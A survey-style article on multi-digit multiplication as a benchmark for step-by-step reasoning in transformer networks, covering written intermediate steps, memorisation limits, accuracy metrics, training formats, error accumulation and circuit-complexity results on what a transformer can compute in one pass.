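# Multi-digit multiplication as a test task for step-by-step reasoning in neural networks

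## Why multiplication is used, and how the calculation works

Researchers use multi-digit multiplication to study how neural networks carry out calculations with several steps. The network receives two whole numbers and has to produce their product. Asked for 12 × 3, it can write "36" immediately, which is direct answering, or it can first write 10 × 3 = 30, then 2 × 3 = 6, then 30 + 6 = 36. These written steps are also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

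Whether a network writes out the steps makes little difference for 12 × 3 but can make a large difference for 4821 × 7396. Most of the research examines why, and whether a network can learn to do without the written steps. This matters beyond arithmetic because large language models now write out steps on problems of all kinds, and people who want to supervise these models read the steps. In multiplication, unlike most other tasks, a reader can check every line.

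### What happens in one pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which in arithmetic experiments are often single digits or signs, so "12 × 3 =" is five tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these lists, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens (an operation called attention). The network uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces one new token, which is added to the text before the next pass begins.

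A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can follow one another within a pass. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) partly attributes language models' poor performance at step-by-step calculation to this limit, since a transformer spends the same computation on a hard problem as on an easy one before producing an output. Written steps get around the limit. Once "30" has been written, every later pass receives it as input at the first layer, just like the digits of the question, so the network doesn't have to hold it in its internal state or work it out again. Nye and colleagues also pointed out that writing removes small errors, because a slightly inaccurate internal value becomes a definite digit, although if that digit is wrong, the later steps start from a wrong number.

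When a network answers directly, it produces one digit per pass, so "36" takes two passes and an eight-digit product takes eight. In each pass, its only input is the question and the answer digits already written. Without written intermediate results, the carries are harder to compute.

### The calculation, column by column

School multiplication reduces to a short formula. Let a₀ be the units digit of one factor, a₁ its tens digit and so on, and let b₀, b₁ and so on be the digits of the other factor. Every product of two digits belongs to one decimal place: tens times units gives tens, tens times tens gives hundreds. The column sum sₖ collects the digit products that belong to place k:

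sₖ = the sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

The answer digit cₖ and the carry rₖ then follow from the column sum and the carry out of the column before:

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit of a number, the half-brackets mean rounding down, and the units column starts with no carry. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation in this form.

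For 12 × 3, the units column is 2·3 = 6 and the tens column is 1·3 = 3. Neither reaches ten, so nothing carries and the answer is 36. The calculation for 12 × 34 has three columns. The units column is 2·4 = 8. The tens column is 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1·3 = 3, and adding the carried 1 makes 4, so the answer is 408. Written steps usually go row by row instead, as on paper. Bai and colleagues illustrate their format with 48 (from 12 × 4), then 360 (from 12 × 30), then the running total 408.

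A product of two four-digit numbers needs sixteen digit products in seven columns, and a final carry can fill an eighth place. This is 4821 × 7396 = 35,656,116:

| Place k | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 1·6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1·9 + 2·6 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 1·3 + 2·9 + 8·6 | 69 | 2 | 71 | 1 |
| 3 | 1·7 + 2·3 + 8·9 + 4·6 | 109 | 7 | 116 | 6 |
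| 4 | 2·7 + 8·3 + 4·9 | 74 | 11 | 85 | 5 |
| 5 | 8·7 + 4·3 | 68 | 8 | 76 | 6 |
| 6 | 4·7 | 28 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The middle columns contain the most products. Column 3 is the only one whose products use all eight input digits, and its answer digit also depends on the carry from the six products to its right. Digits further left depend on even more products, since carries from every lower column can reach them. But the leading digit can usually be found from a rough estimate, without any column work. For example, 4800 × 7400 is about 35.5 million, so the leading digit is 3. The estimate fails only near a boundary where the leading digit changes, as with 3162 × 3162 = 9,998,244 and 3162 × 3163 = 10,001,406. The units digit needs only one product. The middle digits can't be determined from a rough estimate or from a small part of the input.

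Carries are also larger than in addition, where two numbers never produce a carry above 1. The table has a carry of 11. Carries went up to 30 in the training problems of *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026), and 9999 × 9999 produces one of 35. The answer does not record carries. After column 3, a network that answers directly writes the 6 of 116 but not the 11. For column 4, it must either keep the 11 internally or recompute it from the ten products that led to it.

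All of this assumes that the network writes the units digit first. In the ordinary order, it writes the leading digit first, so it has to work out the carries before it writes anything. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) illustrates this with 52 + 148 = 200, where the leading 2 is right only if the carries from the units and the tens have been included. Many experimenters therefore have the network write numbers in reverse, so that 408 becomes 804 and each carry goes to the next digit to be written.

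### What makes it a useful test

A program can generate millions of multiplication problems with their answers. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) generated mathematics questions by program instead of collecting them from people because generated questions are plentiful, their answers are more reliably correct, and the experimenter controls how hard they are. A wrong answer in GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems, may come from misreading the text, a bad plan or a slip in arithmetic, and Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) note in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* that the score does not separate these causes. A bare multiplication problem, by contrast, leaves little to misread and has one right answer. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic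 Tasks with Human Strategies* that every digit of the input affects the answer, whereas a sentence often keeps its meaning when a word is dropped.

Researchers can adjust the difficulty of a multiplication problem by changing the number of digits. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, got 99% of problems right with one-digit factors, 82% with two-digit factors, 43% with three, 13% with four and 5% with five, on 100 problems of each size. Zeros make a problem easier than its length suggests, so Balter and colleagues measure difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the factors by the number of nonzero digits. This gives 9 for 12 × 3 and 64 for 4821 × 7396, but only 16 for 4000 × 7000.

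The experimenter also knows what the steps should be, and can find the line where a calculation went wrong. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small transformer that wrote out its steps and failed every multi-digit multiplication in the test. On 983 × 43, it split the factors correctly and got all six partial products right (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9), but added them up to 43,992 instead of 42,269. The network had learned to multiply single digits and add the right number of zeros. It could not add six numbers in one step, which its training format required because it included no running total. Someone who saw only the score of zero might have missed this and trained the network further on multiplying.

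Balter and colleagues describe three correct procedures that people use to multiply: working through the columns; splitting a factor, so that 47 × 36 becomes 40 × 36 + 7 × 36; and rounding and correcting, so that 49 × 51 becomes (50 − 1)(50 + 1), which is 2500 − 1. In training experiments, a researcher can teach different procedures and compare the results on the same problems. Having several procedures also makes it harder to tell how a trained network reached its answer, because all three give 2499 for 49 × 51.

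### Memorising the answers

A network can also answer correctly without following a procedure. There are 90 × 9 = 810 products of a two-digit number and a nonzero digit, such as 12 × 3, and a network can store them all. With two four-digit factors, there are 9000 × 9000 products, or 81 million.

The storage this takes can be estimated from experiments on memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random data, which can only be memorized, and found that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number set by training). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits, from a similar experiment with random labels. Each of the 810 small products fits into 10 bits, so the whole table needs about 8,000 bits, or a few thousand parameters, perhaps ten thousand on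 the lower estimate. A product of two four-digit numbers takes about 27 bits. Storing all 81 million would take roughly 600 million parameters at the higher capacity and 2.7 billion at the lower, or half as many if the network uses the fact that a × b equals b × a. By comparison, the transformer of Satariyan and colleagues has 4.8 million parameters.

The largest language models would have room to memorize the answers to all the problems, but they would lack the data, because a network can memorize only answers it was trained on. Bai and colleagues trained on 80,800 problems, about a thousandth of the possible ones, and tested on 1,000 others. A network that gets such a test right must have learned something that carries over from one problem to another, though this could be a set of partial regularities rather than the column method.

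Experimenters who make their own data can keep training and test problems apart. Saxton and colleagues chose their sampling so that at most 2% of the test questions could have appeared in training. When a model is trained on web text, it is harder to know what the training data contained. For a problem such as 23 × 18 = 414, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) describes how to count the places in the training text where 23 occurs near 18 or near 414.

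### Two ways to count a right answer

Most studies report exact-match accuracy, the share of problems on which every digit of the answer is right. Per-digit accuracy, the share of digits that are right across all problems, can be much higher. When Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers directly, it got about 81% of the digits right and about 1% of the answers.

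The gap between per-digit and exact-match accuracy is probably due to failures that were concentrated in a few digit positions and occurred in almost every problem. If errors had been independent across the eight digits, 81% accuracy per digit would have made about 18% (0.81⁸) of answers fully correct. A network that always got six digits right and guessed the other two at random would score 77.5% per digit and 1% exact match, much closer to the measured results. Bai and colleagues also recorded error curves for each digit, which show that the failures were in the middle of the number.

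Researchers disagree about how to score answers. Some abilities of language models, including two-digit multiplication, seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, improves smoothly with size when answers earn partial credit based on how many tokens need changing. The survey replies that such a measure may not suit arithmetic. This reply has some force, because 95,656,116 has only one wrong digit but is sixty million more than the correct answer, 35,656,116. Partial credit is useful for tracking what a network learns during training, but someone who needs the product needs every digit to be correct.

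### Where the test comes from

Researchers tested neural networks on multiplication before transformers existed. In 2015 Google researchers built the Neural GPU, a network that repeats the same layers as many times as the input has symbols, so longer numbers get more computation. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. They chose multiplication partly because no known method multiplies numbers in time proportional to their length. They trained 729 versions at a time, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits. Price (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, reported a version that was nearly perfect on decimal numbers of up to 100 digits. It got 2 × 2 right but could fail when both twos had many leading zeros.

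Saxton and colleagues added the transformer to the comparison in 2019, using a large collection of generated school mathematics problems. These included products of ordinary size and, as a separate test, products of numbers larger than those in training. The networks answered directly. The transformer scored 90% or more on questions with only multiplication and division of several numbers, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four operations with brackets, although the answers were of similar size. Saxton and colleagues attributed the drop to the intermediate values that brackets require, and suspected that the network was relying on shallow tricks elsewhere. One of their trained transformers answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but gave 69 when the full stop was missing.

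Two years later, Nogueira and colleagues showed, using only addition and subtraction, that some failures depended on how the numbers were written. Their model, T5, sometimes split 132 into the tokens "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2", so a token could stand for one digit or two. With numbers in this form, it got no five-digit additions right after 1,000 training examples. When each digit was followed by a marker for its decimal place, accuracy was close to 100% on numbers of up to 15 digits. Most of the difference disappeared after ten million training examples. Any claim that transformers cannot do some kind of arithmetic is therefore incomplete without the notation and the amount of training.

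In the same year, Nye and colleagues directly compared answering at once with writing out steps. They trained models on additions of one to eight digits, with or without the carries written out. Models above a certain size solved the task with the steps, but even the largest model tested, with a billion parameters, failed to learn it without them. Multiplication was only part of a harder task, evaluating polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5. Writing a line for each term raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7% after training on such problems, and from 8.8% to 20.1% when the model had seen only four examples in its prompt.

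AI alignment researchers had made the same comparison for a different purpose. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking a sophisticated task into many small, mostly independent ones, so that people can supervise the reasoning as well as the result. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) used multiplication to explain how one might train a network this way. The network would learn single-digit products, multiplication by ten, and how to split larger problems, as in 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. Further training would then teach it to produce in one call the answers that had previously taken it many calls. Evans and colleagues never built the multiplication example, and they warned that a small network might not manage large products in one call however it was trained.

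The research group EleutherAI ran a test of this kind on GPT-3, using nested expressions instead of long products. A typical problem was (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, which is solved from the innermost bracket outwards. The prompt contained ten solved examples, showing either every step or only the answer. On the simplest expressions, GPT-3 was right 66.35% of the time with steps and 15.4% without. With three levels of nesting, accuracy fell to 17.2% with steps and 1.6% without, because a single wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

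Writing out steps also adds tokens, and so forward passes. To test whether the extra length explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank tokens to the same length. Accuracy on the simplest expressions was 13.9%, slightly lower than without the blanks. Extra length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's gain, which leaves the intermediate results as the remaining explanation. GPT-3 had not been trained to use blanks for calculation, however, so a different network might still learn to do so.

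## Training a network on written steps

EleutherAI's prompts gave GPT-3 ten solved examples and relied on what the model had already learned. A researcher can instead train a network on the written steps. Each training example is a line of text with the problem, the steps and the answer, and the network learns to predict every token from the ones before it. During training, the earlier tokens are always correct because they come from the data. In a test, the network receives only the problem, and each step it writes becomes input for the next one, even if it is wrong.

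### What counts as a step

The most detailed formats show every digit's calculation and every carry. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) write out 5847 × 2 this way. They pick out the last digit, 7, multiply it by 2 to get 14, add the carry of 0, compare the total with ten, write 4 and carry 1. Then they pick out the next digit, 4, double it to get 8, add the carry and write 9, and so on until they reach 11,694.

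*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) uses the shorter row-by-row format, in which the steps for 12 × 34 are 48 and 360. A four-digit multiplier gives four rows, which are harder to add all at once, so a running sum can be written after each new row. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) keeps a running sum even for 12 × 36, which has only two rows. The sum starts at 72 and becomes 72 + 360 = 432.

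This is 8331 × 5015 with rows and running sums, the format that Bai and colleagues use for four-digit numbers:

| Calculation | Result | As written, units first |
|---|---|---|
| 8331 × 5 | 41,655 | 55614 |
| 8331 × 10 | 83,310 | 013380 |
| Running sum | 124,965 | 569421 |
| 8331 × 0 (hundreds) | 0 | 0000000 |
| Running sum | 124,965 | 5694210 |
| 8331 × 5000 | 41,655,000 | 00055614 |
| Answer | 41,779,965 | 56997714 |

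On one line, the steps are 55614 + 013380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614. Extra zeros keep each row at a fixed length, including the row for the multiplier's 0. No running sum follows the last row because that sum is the answer. If each digit, plus sign and bracket counts as one token, the steps total 46 tokens, the number that Deng and colleagues report for 4 × 4 problems.

In this format each digit depends on only a few earlier tokens. For example, the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5 depends on 3 × 5 = 15 and the carry from the tens column. That carry is not written in the text, but it can be worked out. The tens column also had 3 × 5 = 15, and the digit written there was 5, so that column received no carry and passed on 1. The hundreds digit is therefore the 6 of 16. This works for every row because multiplying a number by a single digit never produces a carry above 8, so the last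 written digit and the product in its column are enough to identify the carry. They are not enough in direct answering, because incoming carries of 1, 11, 21 and 31 would all lead to the same written digit.

The drawback of written steps is their length. Deng and colleagues' step texts take 46 tokens at 4 × 4, 74 at 5 × 5, 148 at 7 × 7 and 246 at 9 × 9. These counts fit the formula 3n² + n − 6 exactly, where n is the number of digits in each factor, so the growth is quadratic, although Deng and colleagues call it exponential at one point. The formula gives 1,214 tokens for a 20 × 20 problem.

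### GPT-2 Small with and without steps

In 2024 Deng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer transformer from 2019 with 117 million parameters. For each problem size they used 808,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems, with all numbers in reversed order. The scores are exact-match accuracy:

| Problem size | Step tokens | Trained with steps | Trained on answers only |
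|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% |
| 5 × 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% |

Memorisation cannot explain the network's scores when it wrote out the steps, because the training set contained only roughly a trillionth of the about 8 × 10¹⁷ products of two nine-digit numbers. Writing the steps made the network about six times slower than answering directly when it multiplied two four-digit numbers, and eleven times slower with two nine-digit numbers.

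### More computation, or easier things to learn?

Deng and colleagues point out that written steps help a network in two ways. When the network answers, the steps serve as a scratchpad and add forward passes (46 in a 4 × 4 problem). During training, they also provide targets for the intermediate computations. A network trained on answers alone has to learn to compute the digit products, column sums and carries only from errors in the final digits.

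The table above cannot separate the two advantages, since the network trained with steps had both. Most of the theory concerns a simpler problem called parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the bits except one can still only guess the answer. A network that has found only some of the relevant bits therefore does no better than one that has found none, so training has little partial success to build on. Written steps change this because each step depends only on the one before it and the next bit. For the string 1011, the steps are the parities after each bit, which are 1, 1, 0, 1.

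*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that training on written steps can greatly reduce the number of updates a network needs. The task is to find the parity of half the bits in a string, where the network has to learn which half. The steps give the parity of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. With these steps in the training data, the number of updates a simple recurrent network needs grows polynomially with the length of the string, rather than exponentially. In an experiment on 32-bit strings, a transformer the size of BERT-base, a standard language model of the time, learned the task easily with steps but had learned nothing without them after more than two million updates.

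They also extended the proof to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Multiplication is one of these, so by the theorem a network can learn it efficiently from enough written steps. The other half of the theorem shows that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from answers alone, but it does not show that multiplication is one of them.

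*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that even a linear predictor can approximate any efficiently computable function if its training text includes the intermediate results. Malach therefore measures a task's difficulty by the number of intermediate tokens it requires. But here, too, the written steps give the network both extra computation and easier targets, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

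*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest attempt to separate them. It defines the "globality" of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that must be considered together to give any useful information about the answer beyond what a simple count of the tokens gives. The parity of k bits, where k is at most half the string, has globality k, which falls to 2 when the running parity is written out. In the paper's main example, the network is given a list of links that form either one large ring or two rings of n points each, and must decide whether two given points are connected. Any n − 1 of the links look the same in both cases. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task within 100,000 updates once n reached 7.

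Abbe and colleagues then considered a network that can write any number of intermediate tokens, up to a polynomial limit, but gets no guidance on what to write. They proved that such a network still fails to learn a version of the ring problem. In their experiments, a transformer learned the task when the training data contained the right steps, which follow the links from one point to the next.

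This is good evidence that easier targets matter in their own right, but the theorem assumes random position codes, attention in both directions and an idealised form of training. Abbe and colleagues conjecture more generally, but do not prove, that transformers can efficiently begin to learn a task only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. They did not analyse multiplication, but a middle digit of a long product resembles their hard cases because it is the last digit of a large sum, and a few terms of that sum give little information about it. When the written steps include rows and running sums, four or five earlier tokens are enough to determine each digit at any length, provided the network can track its position in the calculation.

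A network may already have enough depth and computation for parity. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) note that a shallow transformer can represent the parity of any number of bits. They trained transformers on examples with and without steps. The networks eventually learned the parity of 11 or 12 bits, but for 50 bits, with steps in only a quarter of the examples, even about ten million examples were too few. They conclude that the obstacle is the number of examples, not the size or depth of the network.

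When a quarter of the training examples contained steps, the network wrote steps about a quarter of the time and was right whenever it did. Otherwise it guessed. If it always gave its most likely output, it never wrote steps and its score stayed at chance, until about a third of the examples contained steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for correct answers, soon raised its score to 100%. Answers with steps were much more likely to be correct than guesses, so the rewards made the network write steps more often. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-2 models trained on multiplication.

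### How many examples the steps save

Training on written steps should take fewer examples than training on direct answers, according to a rough count by Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*. They start from the theorem in learning theory that a rule takes fewer examples to learn reliably if it takes fewer bits to describe. They treat the network as if it filled in a lookup table. If a direct answer depends on N variables with K possible values each, the table has Kᴺ entries. With steps, the network needs one small table for each kind of step, and the table sizes add up instead of multiplying.

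A table that maps every pair of four-digit numbers directly to their product has 10⁸ entries, one for each combination of eight digits. If the written steps include the carries, the network can instead learn one table for multiplying two digits and adding a carry (10 × 10 × 9 = 900 entries) and another for adding two digits and a carry (10 × 10 × 2 = 200). It must also learn which digits to use next, but that rule does not depend on the digits' values.

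Unlike a lookup table, a real network might learn direct answers with much less data if its structure suits the procedure, according to Kang and colleagues. They tested the idea on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Llama-2 7B, an open language model from 2023, did better after training on 1,000 examples with steps than on 7,000 without. Each example with steps contains more text to learn from, so the comparison is not entirely even.

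In 2023, Lee and colleagues measured the saving more closely on three-digit addition. They trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on four formats. The plain format gives only the sum, and the reversed format gives the sum with its units digit first. The brief-steps format lists the digit and carry for each column, and the detailed-steps format also gives the remaining digits and the sum so far.

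| Format | Examples needed for 100% | Tokens per example | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | – |
| Reversed | more than 4,000 | 15 | more than 60,000 |
| Brief steps | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 |
| Detailed steps | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 |

Written steps reduced the number of training examples needed but made each one longer. Reversing the sum took the fewest tokens to teach addition, but this ranking does not carry over to multiplication. When Lee and colleagues trained on products of numbers with up to two digits, detailed steps helped a great deal and reversing alone helped little. A likely reason is that each digit of a reversed sum depends on only two input digits and a carry of 0 or 1, while each digit of a reversed product still depends on a whole column of digit products.

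In another experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether the content of the steps matters. They replaced the digits and carries in the brief steps with random ones but left the final sums correct. The network still reached full accuracy but needed more examples, so correct steps made addition faster to learn but were not necessary. The plain format never reached 100%, so the extra passes through the network may also have helped, even when the tokens in them were meaningless. Addition is too easy for these results to show whether the same is true of multiplication.

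The best evidence from multiplication that written steps help by giving the network easier targets comes from Deng and colleagues. They gradually removed the steps from GPT-2 Small's training text until it answered directly, with at least 95% accuracy at all four problem sizes. The network could evidently do the calculation in far fewer passes, but it had not learned how from ordinary training on answers.

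### How large a step can be

Written steps help only if the network can do each one. The small transformer that failed on 983 × 43 had multiplied the digits correctly, but its format required it to sum as many as nine products in one step. According to *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, an October 2026 study, more training hardly helped. In an earlier version, 100,000 updates brought accuracy to 100% on addition and subtraction but only 8% on multiplication. The best multiplication score on a larger test of 1,000 problems was 11.2%.

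The same network could add two numbers almost perfectly, so the study proposes adding the products one at a time: 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700, then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900, and so on up to 42,269. Nobody has yet tested this on that network. Some of its errors may also have had other causes, since the study used a single training run, sampled output tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, and split numbers into tokens of uneven length.

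The study's division results support the same explanation, and for division the author did test a new format. The original long-division steps required the network to guess large multiples of the divisor, and it got 4% of the problems right. The new format worked through the dividend digit by digit, so 3024 ÷ 6 began with 30 ÷ 6 = 5. Accuracy for single-digit divisors then rose to 86.7% on 300 new problems. The training also introduced the tasks in order of difficulty, but the same kind of ordering had produced only 4% with the old format.

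Lee and colleagues found a similar difference in subtraction. For 128 − 367, the network worked through the columns in one format and corrected the sign at the end (−300 + 61 = −239). In the other, it compared the two numbers first and swapped them if the second was larger, as most people would. The network was considerably less accurate with the second format. Most of the errors came from the comparison, which required it to process both numbers as wholes in a single step.

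For sines and square roots, Lee and colleagues wrote out the successive approximations of standard numerical methods. These steps helped little, probably because each one involved powers or divisions about as hard as the original problem.

A format can also conflict with a model's earlier training. When Lee and colleagues trained the largest version of GPT-3 on 1,000 subtractions, it scored 84.8% with plain answers, 15.4% with brief steps and 99.5% with detailed ones. They suggest that the model had to unlearn its usual way of writing subtraction, and the brief steps apparently didn't help enough to make up for this. The small transformer was trained from scratch, so it had no earlier format to unlearn.

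In January 2026, Ben Slama and Armetta broke the calculation into very small steps and trained a model on each kind of step separately before training it on whole problems. They used the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained it first on single-digit products and small additions, then on picking a given digit out of a number, then on attaching a digit to the left of a number. Finally, they trained it on 1,800 full calculations, each multiplying a four- to six-digit number by a single digit. It got 42.1% of the test problems right, against 13.5% for a model trained on the full calculations without the earlier stages. The staged model often stopped too early, so a program repeatedly prompted it to continue, which may account for some of the gain.

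A network trained in stages can lose one skill while learning another. Llama 3.2 kept all its component skills at 99% or better through the first three stages. In the October 2026 study, the training data ran out and restarted from the beginning, which covered only addition and subtraction. Accuracy on division by a single digit then fell from 86.7% to zero.

### How errors add up

Using smaller steps increases the number of steps at which the network can make an error. If each of the 46 step tokens in a 4 × 4 problem is right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance that all 46 are right is 0.99⁴⁶, or about 0.63. For the 246 tokens of a 9 × 9 problem, it is about 0.08. GPT-2 Small scored 100% on 9 × 9 problems, rounded to the nearest percent. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every token, its error rate was at most about one in 50,000 tokens.

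Larger steps have the same problem. The 4 × 4 format produces seven numbers, including the answer. A network that wrote each number in one step with 90% accuracy would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The best step size depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the steps get larger. For general mathematics problems, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at an intermediate length of reasoning. For longer answers, the model was prompted to explain and check each step, so the longer answers did not just divide the work into smaller steps.

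The 0.63 figure is only a rough guide, because some tokens are easier to get wrong than others. In the text for 8331 × 5015, seven of the 46 tokens are plus signs or brackets, and six are zeros that only shift a row into place. If the network never gets these wrong and has a 1% error rate on each of the other 33, the chance that the whole text is correct is 72%.

Errors at different steps need not be independent. If each of 46 steps has a 1% error rate and the errors all fall on the same few difficult problems, up to 99% of the texts could be free of errors. Wies and colleagues proved that, however the errors are related, the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the single steps, so at least 54% of the answers are right in this example. For this bound to apply, each step's error rate must be measured on the same kind of problem, with all earlier steps correct.

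Ben Slama and Armetta's results show how much depends on that condition. Multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit takes about five products, five additions, five digit selections and five attachments. When they tested these skills separately, the model's accuracy was between 99% and 99.8%. At those rates, at least 90% of the full calculations should have been right, however the errors were related, but only 42.1% were. The model must therefore have done worse on the steps inside a long calculation than on the same steps alone, or lost its place between them.

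A wrong token does not always spoil the tokens after it. Lee and colleagues gave their addition network a reversed sum in which the first two digits were random and wrong, and asked for the third. The network's third digit was right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. The network added the digits of the original problem and used the wrong digits only to work out the carry. An error does more damage in a running sum, because the next addition starts from the wrong number.

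Models that check their work can fully recover from an error. *Through the Valley* (2025) describes small language models trained on long worked solutions and tested on 400 arithmetic problems. After training on 8,000 solutions, most models wrote much longer answers and got far fewer right, as expected if errors compound. Accuracy gradually recovered with more training data, and a model trained on 64,000 solutions was better at verifying its steps.

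DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, fits the simple calculation even less well. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model always succeeded on multiplications up to 6 × 6 digits, however long its reasoning was, and almost always failed beyond 12 × 12 digits. If the error rate per token were constant, accuracy would have fallen as the reasoning got longer, even on the small multiplications.

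## Training a network to give the answer directly

GPT-2 Small learned to multiply two 5-digit numbers perfectly from written steps but got only 1% right after training on answers alone. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can in principle multiply numbers of any length directly if the layers are wide enough. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft trained a network of GPT-2 Small's size to do this almost perfectly for numbers of up to 12 digits. A limit on consecutive operations in a forward pass therefore doesn't explain the failures, and most of the evidence points to the choice of training problems.

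### Multiplying in a fixed number of operations

Complexity theorists describe such calculations with circuits made of gates, each of which turns several bits into one. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is how many operations have to follow one another. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks for at most three 1s outputs 0 for 110011, because the input has four (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022, *The Parallelism Tradeoff*). The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve at constant depth with a number of gates that grows only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Longer inputs can therefore take more gates but no more depth.

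Multiplication is in TC⁰, although on paper each carry has to wait for the one before. A circuit can compute all the digit products at the same time and then all the column sums, because adding up a column is a form of counting. For 4821 × 7396, the column sums from right to left are 6, 21, 69, 109, 74, 68 and 28. The circuit can postpone the carries by splitting each sum into its digits and putting every digit in its proper place:

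| Part of the column sums | Number |
|---|---|
| Units digits | 8,849,916 |
| Tens digits, one place further left | 26,706,200 |
| Hundreds digits, two places further left | 100,000 |
| Total | 35,656,116 |

Only three numbers remain to be added, and addition doesn't need a chain of carries either. When a circuit adds two numbers, a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to at least nine. The circuit can check this for all columns at once. Longer factors have column sums with more digits, which would leave more numbers to add, but a circuit can always reduce these numbers to two by summing neighbouring columns in blocks.

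A transformer resembles such a circuit. Attention combines information from all earlier tokens in one operation, and the layers provide the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. That precision is enough to store a position in the input but not the whole input. They suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have a similar limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the proof to precision far beyond practical levels, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

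An upper limit does not show that a transformer can multiply. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the converse, that every problem in TC⁰ can be solved directly by a transformer of constant depth with logarithmic precision and polynomial width. Width is the length of the list of numbers the network keeps for each token. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave a construction for multiplication. Its number of layers is the same for factors of any length, and its width grows with the square of the number of digits. It writes the product in the ordinary order, so it can find the leading digit first, even when that digit depends on all the carries.

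Blank tokens can replace some of the network's width. According to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025), a transformer with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if it receives enough blank tokens. They did not improve GPT-3's performance in EleutherAI's test, but GPT-3 had not been trained to use them.

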